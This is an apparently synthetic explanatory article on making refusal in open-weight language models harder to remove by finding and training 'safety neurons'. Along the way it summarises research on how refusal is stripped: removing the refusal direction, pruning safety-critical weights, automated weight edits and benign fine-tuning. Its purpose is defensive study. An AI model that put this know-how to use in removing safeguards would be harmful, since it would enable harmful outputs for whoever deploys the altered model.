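# Building refusal into a language model's neurons so that it is hard to remove

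## What a neuron is, how a model learns to refuse, and who might undo it

A large language model refuses when it declines a request, such as when a user asks how to rob a bank and the model replies that it can't help with that. Developers train a chat model to refuse after it has learned to write. Like everything else the model can do, this behaviour is stored in billions of numbers called weights or parameters, and anyone who can change those numbers can change the behaviour. Anyone can download, inspect and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so potentially many people could change how it responds to such requests.

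Researchers have found that a model's refusals depend largely on a small share of its neurons. This makes refusal easier to remove, but it also suggests ways to protect it. A developer can look for those neurons and strengthen them, train the model to refuse without them, or add new ones.

### Inside a feed-forward layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to the vector twice. First, an attention module brings in information from other positions, so the vector at the end of a question can reflect what came earlier. Then a feed-forward module, which many papers call an MLP, processes the vector at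 each position separately.

Most current models use a version of the feed-forward module with the name SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. In the notation of Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, it computes

output = W_down ( silu(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here x is the incoming vector, the three W's are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function silu(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

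This looks like one big operation, but it splits into many small ones. Take a single row of W_gate and call it g, the matching row of W_up and call it u, and the matching column of W_down and call it d. Together they compute

activation = silu(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution = activation × d

and the output of the whole layer is just the sum of these contributions. That is a neuron: a pair of reading weights, g and u, which settle when it is active and how strongly, and a writing vector, d, which settles what it adds to the residual stream. Imagine that g and u both match a pattern that appears after requests for weapons, and that d makes "I can't" a more likely start to the answer. The neuron would then act as a tiny rule for refusing such requests. Real neurons are rarely that neat.

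Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 14,336, so the model has 458,752 neurons. The residual stream is 4,096 numbers long, and each neuron has three times that many weights, or 12,288. Together the neurons hold about 5.6 billion weights, roughly 70% of the model. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) counts 350,208 neurons across 36 layers in the smaller Qwen3-4B. A set of 500 neurons would be about 0.1% of the Llama model's total.

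A neuron has access to only one token position at a time. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that a neuron therefore cannot identify the harmful word in a request by itself. It can only transform or stabilise a signal that attention has already brought into the residual stream.

A long-standing worry is that neurons are the wrong thing to study, because many seem to respond to unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. If refusal neurons were polysemantic, strengthening one would change other behaviour too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that this worry is overdone. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that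 some neurons are polysemantic, and they tested only one model, so a developer would still want to check what else a neuron does before changing it.

### How refusal gets into the weights

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model has no particular habit of refusing requests. It learns to refuse in post-training, and *RISA* (2026) outlines how post-training methods developed. Researchers first learned a reward function from pairs of outputs that people had compared, then used reinforcement learning to push a model toward higher reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT added a stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which came later, learns directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

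To teach refusal in the imitation stage, the developer mixes ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights so that each target answer becomes more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusals making up about 5% of the data are often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The developer can also change how much each kind of data counts. In the version that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes, a coefficient α multiplies the loss on harmful prompts and 1 − α multiplies the loss on harmless ones. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety but may make the model less useful.

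A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so developers also track false refusals. For Llama 3, Meta collected borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones but should be answered, such as one asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta trained the models on these alongside adversarial prompts in both the imitation stage and DPO. The 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety.

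To see what this training changes inside a model, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. A simple classifier could already tell harmful from harmless prompts using the base models' internal activations, and post-training did not systematically improve that. They measured refusal by how much more each module's addition to the residual stream favoured refusal words over compliance words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. By this measure, the feed-forward modules' contribution rose in all 18 pairs, and attention's rose in 12. The feed-forward contribution also moved toward the end of the network, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median 23% of the positive contribution before post-training and 64% after it. The measure depends on a chosen list of words, although the shift was much weaker for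 control word lists.

Post-training mostly seems to connect a model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests to a new behavior, refusal. Much of the connecting happens in late feed-forward layers, which is why someone who wants to make refusal hard to remove would look at neurons.

### The refusal direction

Much of the work on neurons relies on an earlier finding about the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The direction of the resulting vector is the refusal direction. Adding this vector to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the direction made models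 mostly stop refusing harmful requests. This held for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering dangerous requests but also, for instance, questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, by about the same amount, and only the manner of refusing differed. Without the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so a single direction does not account for every kind of refusal. A single direction is still useful for studying how models refuse harmful requests. It also helps describe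 a neuron's part in refusal, because a neuron whose writing vector points along the refusal direction pushes the model toward refusing whenever its activation is positive.

### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the weight tables. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so training it takes far fewer computing resources. Pruning permanently sets chosen neurons or weights to zero, without any training. Ablation switches neurons off temporarily so that researchers can see what depends on them.

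Refusal can weaken even when the weights of the neurons that carry it don't change. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA only to the attention modules, leaving the weights of every feed-forward neuron unchanged, and refusal still weakened in many of their models. A neuron's activation depends on its input as well as its weights, and attention supplies part of that input. A classifier fitted on the original model could still pick out harmful requests at the last token of the request. At the last token before the answer, harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side, and those the model went on to answer had drifted furthest. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the weaker refusal, but the result suggests that freezing the refusal neurons' weights may not be enough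 to preserve refusal.

### Counting failures

The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

ASR = (1/|H|) × Σ 1[Judge(answer to x) = unsafe]

where H is the set of harmful requests, the sum runs over every request x in it, and the bracket counts 1 when the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. The name is a bit misleading, since researchers also use it when nobody has attacked anything.

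The judge is normally another language model, and the results depend heavily on its judgments. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes less compute, but it cannot tell whether the rest of the answer contains anything harmful. *Perturbation Probing* reports that switching off 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the format of its replies to 80% of 520 harmful prompts but produced almost no harmful answers. A phrase search could easily count those changed replies as failures to refuse.

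Judge models make mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators over the same 1,040 answers and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, where human labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Moving the cutoff on a five-point scale changed the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, even though the judge's scores stayed the same. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked four judges against human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. A difference of a few percentage points between papers with different judges therefore means very little, unlike a jump from 1% to 50%.

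### Who might undo it

A safeguard can face three quite different parties, and it makes little sense to call one "robust" without saying against whom.

The most innocent of those who might undo refusal is a customer who fine-tunes a model for some ordinary purpose and weakens refusal by accident. Cao and colleagues produced 138 such models by fine-tuning eight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of them, harmful compliance (their name for the attack success rate) rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks, it answered 34% to 59% with LoRA and 53% to 84% with full fine-tuning. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions left its refusals intact, but the same mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Runs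 that differed only in their random seed produced results as much as 26 points apart.

Guo and colleagues measured attack success rates as high as 85.7% after training on just 100 harmless examples. They also found that a few safety examples could restore refusal, which fits the idea that the model still registers harmfulness. The customer has no reason to object to such a repair, but may never notice the damage because the model keeps doing its ordinary job.

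A second kind of party wants to remove refusal without training the model. Muhamed and colleagues describe a user with limited resources who knows which defence the developer has applied, and who can read the weights, edit them directly and run the model on test prompts. In their tests, the most successful of 200 automated weight edits left the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering 88.7% of harmful requests. With automated tools, this editing takes almost no skill, and public sites already host thousands of "uncensored" variants. Most people who run such a variant will be using one that someone else edited.

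Finally, a motivated party with data and compute can retrain the model on harmful examples and keep trying settings until something works. This is the hardest test for any safeguard. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 after harmless and malicious changes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. A safeguard that fails against this party may still be worth having if it works against the other two, who are probably far more numerous.

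### Why the weights matter most for open models

A closed model is available only through its developer's own service. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Refusal training is one of several protections for such a model. Another is a filter like Meta's Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. In Meta's tests, it cut violations by 65% on average but also increased false refusals. Users can't skip a filter that runs on the developer's servers, but someone who has downloaded the main model can run it without one.

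The problem is more pressing because open-weight models are nearly as capable as the leading closed ones. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025) put them less than a year behind, and Hossain and colleagues (2026) described the lag as only several months.

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they are applied before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. The last two require control over the fine-tuning, which a company has when customers train models on its servers. With open weights, the developer doesn't have that control and cannot recall a released copy to fix it. That leaves only the defences applied before release, which have to be in the weights.

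## Finding the neurons that carry refusal

A developer who wants to protect a model's safety neurons, the neurons whose activity helps it refuse harmful requests, first has to find them. Even a small model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore use a selector, a procedure that scores every neuron and picks the highest scorers. Most selectors need a probe set, which contains harmful prompts and often harmless ones too. Researchers run these prompts through the model and record its activations.

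The main difficulty is that a neuron can be very active on harmful requests and still have nothing to do with the refusal. Imagine a tiny model with four neurons, and a user who asks it how to make a bomb. A *refusal neuron* makes "I can't" a more likely start to the answer, and a *compliance neuron* makes "Sure" more likely. A *topic neuron* registers that the text is about explosives, which has no effect on whether the model refuses. Finally, a *grammar neuron* helps the model write correct English, whatever the subject. Their numbers might look like this:

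| Neuron | Activation, harmful prompt | Activation, harmless prompt | Activation, harmful prompt, before safety training | Gradient of refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Compliance | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| Topic | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Grammar | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

The refusal loss is high when the model is unlikely to refuse, so a negative gradient means that more activation would make a refusal more likely. A good selector should pick the refusal neuron and none of the other three.

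### Fitting a classifier

The simplest selector is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of activations and predicts "harmful" when the sum is above some cutoff. Researchers can fit one to each layer, or to each smaller part of a layer, and pick the parts where it is most accurate. In the toy model, this method wrongly favors the topic neuron as the best safety neuron of the four, because it has the largest gap between harmful and harmless prompts (3.0 against 0.1).

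Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found the same problem in a real model. They fitted a classifier to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama2-7B-chat, the parallel units that make up its attention modules. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Because so many heads scored this high, accuracy does little to show which of them matter. For the same loss of refusal, pruning the heads with the highest accuracy also damaged the model's general ability more than pruning weights chosen by a better method.

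Classifiers on whole layers have the same weakness. Weng and colleagues found that these classifiers work well even on base models. A classifier shows where a model represents harmfulness, but a selector also has to identify which neurons turn that representation into a refusal.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked at what safety training changes. They took one version of a model after the imitation stage and another after further training with DPO on examples of harmless behaviour. Both versions processed the same text, a prompt followed by the first version's own answer, so that a difference in activation could not come from a difference in wording. Each neuron's change score is

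change score = √( (1/T) × Σ (activation before − activation after)² )

where the sum runs over all T token positions in the answers. With 200 prompts, this gave about 40,000 activations for each neuron. Because of the square, a neuron that became less active scores as highly as one that became more active by the same amount.

In the toy model, the refusal neuron gets a change score of 1.5, the compliance neuron 0.4, and the other two get zero. The topic neuron is no longer a problem, since it was just as active before the training. The selector could still pick neurons that have little to do with safety, because safety training may also change the tone or length of a model's answers.

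The comparison only makes sense if a neuron keeps its role throughout training. To ensure this, Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which trains a multiplier for each activation and leaves the original weights unchanged. Developers often train all the weights instead, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this would affect the safety neurons.

A high change score doesn't prove that a neuron affects the answer, so they also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it runs. They did this for every token of an answer:

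1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the less safe model on the same text, replacing the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text, and start again.

A separate model then scored each finished answer for harmfulness, with lower scores meaning safer answers. Patching about 20,000 neurons was enough to make the less safe models behave much like the safety-trained ones. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, Llama-2's score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly better than the safety-trained version's −11.8. Those neurons were 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

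Chen and colleagues say this recovers over 90% of the safety performance, which is a bit generous for Gemma. Their BeaverTails figures work out to 102% of the improvement between the two versions for Llama-2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, the same calculation gives 71% to 82%, which is still a lot for a few percent of the neurons.

To check that the choice of neurons mattered, Chen and colleagues copied activations from the safer model into 20,000 randomly chosen neurons of the other model, taking the same number from each layer as in the real set, and found no effect. The effect also fell quickly for sets of 20,000 taken from further down the ranking. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, so the method isn't just picking up noise from one training run.

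What these neurons do is much less clear. Chen and colleagues checked which words the writing vectors of the top neurons in Llama-2 make more likely, and found none related to safety. One neuron promoted words related to food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. They acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how.

Many of the neurons also matter for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues trained another version of each model to be more helpful, applied the same selector, and found around 15,000 neurons on both lists. In the safe version of Llama-2, they then replaced the activations of these shared neurons with those from the helpful version. The safe version's helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points, but its harmfulness score also rose by 9.7. Adjusting these neurons to protect refusal will therefore probably change the model's ordinary answers too. The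 later conference version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, still reports that about 5% of neurons are safety neurons.

### Subtracting what the model needs for other tasks

Wei and colleagues had tried to deal with this kind of overlap directly. Their 2024 paper uses the word "neuron" for a single entry in a weight matrix, so it is really about weights. For each weight they computed what researchers call a SNIP score, which comes from earlier work on pruning:

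importance = average of | weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight |

This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed it once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. Then they took a set difference:

safety-critical weights = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility)

So a weight counts only if it matters a lot for refusing and is not among the most important weights for everything else.

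When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without the subtraction, Llama2-7B-chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights eliminated nearly all refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5. As a check, they also removed the weights with the *lowest* safety scores, which made the model slightly more resistant to one kind of attack.

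In the toy model, this method would correctly leave out the grammar neuron, which supports refusal only because refusals are written in English. But it would not separate the refusal neuron from the compliance neuron. The formula takes an absolute value, so a part of the model that works against refusal scores as high as one that works for it.

The 3% figure calls for some caution. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even if it contained nothing harmful, and they tested only Llama-2 chat models. Their result also concerns how easily refusal breaks, which doesn't imply that protecting the same weights would preserve refusal. When they froze those weights, fine-tuning still weakened it.

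### Estimating the effect of removing a neuron

A more recent selector keeps the sign. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, score the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, so their neurons are neurons in the usual sense. They pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and compute the refusal loss,

L = − Σ log p(next token of the refusal)

which sums over the tokens of the refusal only. Now suppose that someone sets a neuron's activation a to zero. The activation changes by −a, and for small changes the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the change in activation:

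change in L ≈ −a × ∂L/∂a

Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. If the result is positive, removing the neuron would make the refusal less likely, so the neuron supports refusal. Xie and colleagues keep the positive values and turn the rest into zeros:

score = average of max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

The average runs over token positions and prompts.

The refusal neuron has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of −0.3, which gives a score of 0.6. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, an increase of 0.6 multiplies the probability of the refusal by about 0.55, so a refusal with a probability of 80% would drop to about 44%. The compliance neuron also has an activation of 2.0, but its gradient is +0.3. The product is −0.6 and the score is 0. Here is how the different methods rate all four neurons:

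| Neuron | Gap between harmful and harmless prompts | Change score | Absolute value of activation × gradient | Signed Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Compliance | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Topic | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The signed score handles the topic and compliance neurons correctly but still assigns some importance to the grammar neuron, so a developer may want to combine it with something like Wei and colleagues' subtraction. The signed score also takes little compute, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron and the method doesn't need a second version of the model.

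The approximation works best for small changes, so it can be far off when an activation goes from 2.0 to zero. It also scores neurons one at a time, so two neurons that can stand in for each other may both get low scores even though removing both would stop the model from refusing. Because the formula sets negative values to zero before averaging, a neuron that supports refusal at one token (+0.6) and opposes it equally at the next (−0.6) scores 0.3 instead of zero.

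Another weakness is that someone has to write the target refusal in advance, even though open-ended conversations have no fixed correct answer. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* addresses this with a gradient method based on similarity. It also reports that some neurons hinder safety training when developers fine-tune them along with the rest, which is another reason to consider the direction of a neuron's influence as well as the size of that influence.

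### Why the reported shares differ

Estimates of how many safety neurons there are vary considerably. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, report that they make up less than 1% of the parameters and are mostly in attention. Chen and colleagues report figures of up to almost 6%, all in feed-forward layers. Much of the difference comes from what each paper counts and where it sets its cutoff.

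| Work | Unit | Where the list stops | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | When patching restores most of the safety | 2.9% to 5.7% of neurons |
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | When refusal fails but accuracy stays above 0.5 | Under 3% of weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons, including those in attention | When a neuron is no longer consistently crucial for harmful queries | Under 1% of parameters |
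| Xie and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | At a budget fixed in advance | 8,000 neurons by default |

A set of neurons can be a different share of a model's neurons than of its parameters. Each neuron in Llama-2's 7B model has 12,288 weights, so Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons hold about 246 million. They make up 5.7% of the model's neurons but less than 4% of its parameters, because attention has parameters too. Wei and colleagues' 3% comes to a similar number of weights, roughly 200 million, but they ranked weights within each row of a matrix, so their set can include a few weights from nearly every neuron and no complete neuron.

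The percentage is even less informative when the number of neurons is fixed in advance. Xie and colleagues' 8,000 neurons would be 1.7% of Llama 3's 8B model and 2.3% of Qwen3-4B, and we can't learn how either model refuses from those percentages. As for location, Chen and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, as did Xie and colleagues, so neither group could have found safety neurons in attention even if there were many.

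### Testing the selectors against each other

A list of neurons that seem to carry refusal can be an artifact of the method used to find them. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Common methods, including classifiers and attribution, can produce plausible explanations even for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, as Chen and colleagues did with random neurons.

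*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on seven selectors. One was random, and three used simple measures: weight size, weight size times input size (Wanda), and average activation. The other three use attribution, which traces a model's output back to the parts that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the units of each layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path, here in 16 steps, whereas the Taylor score uses the gradient at a single point. The third combines the LRP and IG rankings. In this paper, a unit is a row of any weight matrix, so the reading weights g and u of one neuron count as two units.

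They first tested whether the selectors could identify the rows a model needs for ordinary text. They removed the 30% of rows that each selector ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. With a good selector, perplexity should rise only a little. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose to about 140,000 with average activation and 360,000 with Wanda, so both had given low ranks to rows the model badly needed. It was 830 with LRP, 98 with IG, and 66 with the combination.

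The two bad selectors were the most consistent. Their rankings hardly changed when Eswar and colleagues used 8 text samples instead of 128, with rank correlations above 0.99, compared with 0.91 for LRP. A selector can make the same mistake every time, so a stable ranking can still be wrong, though researchers often treat stability as a sign that a ranking is right. The 95% overlap between Chen and colleagues' training runs is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, but their patching results don't depend on it.

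In the second comparison, Eswar and colleagues tested refusal. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they scored each row by its effect on the gap between typical refusal openings and typical compliant ones, then switched off the rows that most favoured compliance on the harmful prompts. When the attribution selectors chose the rows, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 82% to 95% of requests involving hate or crime. Choosing rows by average activation instead reduced refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. As with the topic neuron, the most active rows are not the ones that matter for the behaviour.

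To test whether the attribution methods had found more than the right layers, Eswar and colleagues replaced the rows LRP selected with random rows, keeping the number in each layer the same. Refusals of hateful requests averaged 27% with the random rows and 81% with LRP's, so the choice of rows within a layer matters.

No method of selecting neurons was consistently best across models. Integrated gradients beat layer-wise relevance propagation in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but neither led consistently on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. To choose between them, a developer would have to repeat the comparison on their own model.

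These results are only indirect evidence about safety neurons, because Eswar and colleagues tested for rows that work *against* refusal. They also didn't include Chen and colleagues' change score or a simple activation-times-gradient score like the one Xie and colleagues use. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of LRP's top rows hold feed-forward reading weights, but so do two thirds of all the model's rows, so the concentration is modest and isn't strong support for looking at feed-forward neurons.

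### Evidence that refusal is spread out

The more serious problem for any selector is that there may not be one correct list. LRP and IG both worked in the refusal test, but they selected mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on either, and got 3% to 6%. For two lists of 1,000 rows, 5% would mean about 95 rows in common. Random lists would overlap by only 0.5%, so the agreement is more than chance, but it's too small to suggest that the two methods found the same mechanism.

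A set of neurons is *sufficient* for a behaviour if acting on that set alone produces the behaviour, and *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. Chen and colleagues' patching experiment shows that about 20,000 neurons are nearly sufficient to make a model safe. It doesn't show that the safety-trained model would become unsafe without them, since other neurons might do the same job. Eswar and colleagues say they tested for sufficiency, not necessity. Necessity matters more for making refusal hard to remove, and testing it requires ablation.

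Work on toxic language suggests that the effects of training are spread across more neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that neurons promoting toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. An earlier explanation was that DPO makes models less toxic by turning down a small number of these neurons. The rest of the effect came from shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, which Yang and colleagues sort into four groups, two that reduce toxicity and two that promote its opposite. Together, the four groups reproduced DPO's effect.

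Avoiding toxic language isn't the same as refusing a request, so these percentages may not carry over to refusal. Still, the result fits well with Chen and colleagues' list of food words and closing brackets. In both cases, neurons obviously related to the behaviour account for little of it, and much of the effect comes from neurons that nobody would have picked by their meaning. This favours selectors that measure changes or effects over those that rely on neuron descriptions.

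Refusal also seems to have backups across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even the layer with the most effective refusal direction is dispensable. Researchers also disagree about how refusal works. Eswar and colleagues cite papers that trace it to a single direction, to several independent directions, and to a single neuron that is enough on its own. These findings could all be partly right if a model can produce a refusal in many ways and each method finds a different one.

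Which rows rank highest also depends on the kind of harm. In Qwen3-8B, Eswar and colleagues found that the top rows for hate and crime overlapped by 44.5%, and those for medical and legal requests by 28.7%. The overlap between these two pairs was at most 13%. A developer who probes only with requests about crime might therefore protect refusal of crime and very little else.

Given all this, Xie and colleagues seem about right to treat their list of neurons as the dominant route to refusal for the current model, data and objective, which can change when any of those do.

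### Whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit

All of these selectors score neurons individually. Because of polysemanticity, many researchers doubted for years that this made sense. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Opinion began to change in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as those learned features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its main evidence for tangled neurons, much of which came from one old image model with design problems.

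In Goodfire's technical paper, which followed in November, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in roughly the top or bottom 3%, where the descriptions were also most precise. This suggests that a developer's probe set should include prompts that activate neurons strongly, since developers can learn little about a neuron's function from weak activations.

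Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined neurons by their outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They point out that a neuron may respond to unrelated inputs and still add something sensible each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, and that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers. A refusal neuron that is also active on some harmless prompts may therefore be easier to explain than it seems, although strengthening it would still affect those prompts.

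*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), disputes the optimistic reading. It repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. With the same limit on the rise in loss, some models needed a much higher share of their neurons than the 7.8% in Goodfire's model. For example, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest needed 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons needed for each token rises, about twentyfold within the Gemma 3 family. So even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a developer working on a large model would have far more neurons to check than one working on a small model.

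Refusal could easily depend on many neurons, even if most of them have a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Reading neurons is therefore an easy way to get a list of candidates, but a developer would still need patching or ablation to find out which of them the model uses to refuse.

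## Strengthening or freezing the neurons that already carry refusal

Once a developer has a list of safety neurons, they can train only those neurons to make refusal more reliable. Whoever fine-tunes the model later can freeze these neurons while the rest of the model learns a new task, or restore them afterward to undo the damage from fine-tuning.

### Training only the safety neurons

SN-Tune, which Zhao and colleagues built on their selector, fine-tunes only the safety neurons. The developer trains the model on harmful questions paired with refusals and sets the gradients to zero outside those neurons, so each update changes only about 0.5% of the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, and in Llama2-7B-Chat 77% of their safety neurons were in attention.

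The training takes only two to four minutes and makes one pass over 50 documents. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models with plain harmful requests and with three automated methods of writing jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. Averaged over the four tests, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 2.0% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 70.8% to 4.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 63.2% to 69.6%.

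SN-Tune also worked on base models. It lowered the attack success rate of the Llama2-7B base model from 98.8% to 5.3%. This fits the idea that base models can already distinguish harmful requests, and that training only has to link those requests to a refusal. The term "safety neurons" is a bit odd, though, for a model that hasn't learned to refuse.

The amount of training needs careful tuning, because too much damages the model's general ability. When the Llama2 base model was trained for ten passes over the data instead of one, its attack success rate and general ability score both fell to zero. Even three passes at a tenth of the recommended learning rate cut the ability score from about 30 to 6.8.

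This sensitivity may explain why SN-Tune did so badly when another group tested it. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten models and tested them on 1,000 jailbreaks. The average attack success rate was 50.4%, compared with 44.5% for the same models without extra training. Phi-4's rate rose from 25.2% to 56.1%. With a different judge model, SN-Tune lowered the average from 17.0% to 11.2%, so the direction of the effect depended on the judge. Behrouzi and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and may not have found its best settings, but I would not expect every developer to find them either.

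Another limit is that safety neurons differ between languages. Zhao and colleagues looked for them in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the lists for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, so strengthening the neurons found in English may do little to make the model refuse harmful requests in Thai.

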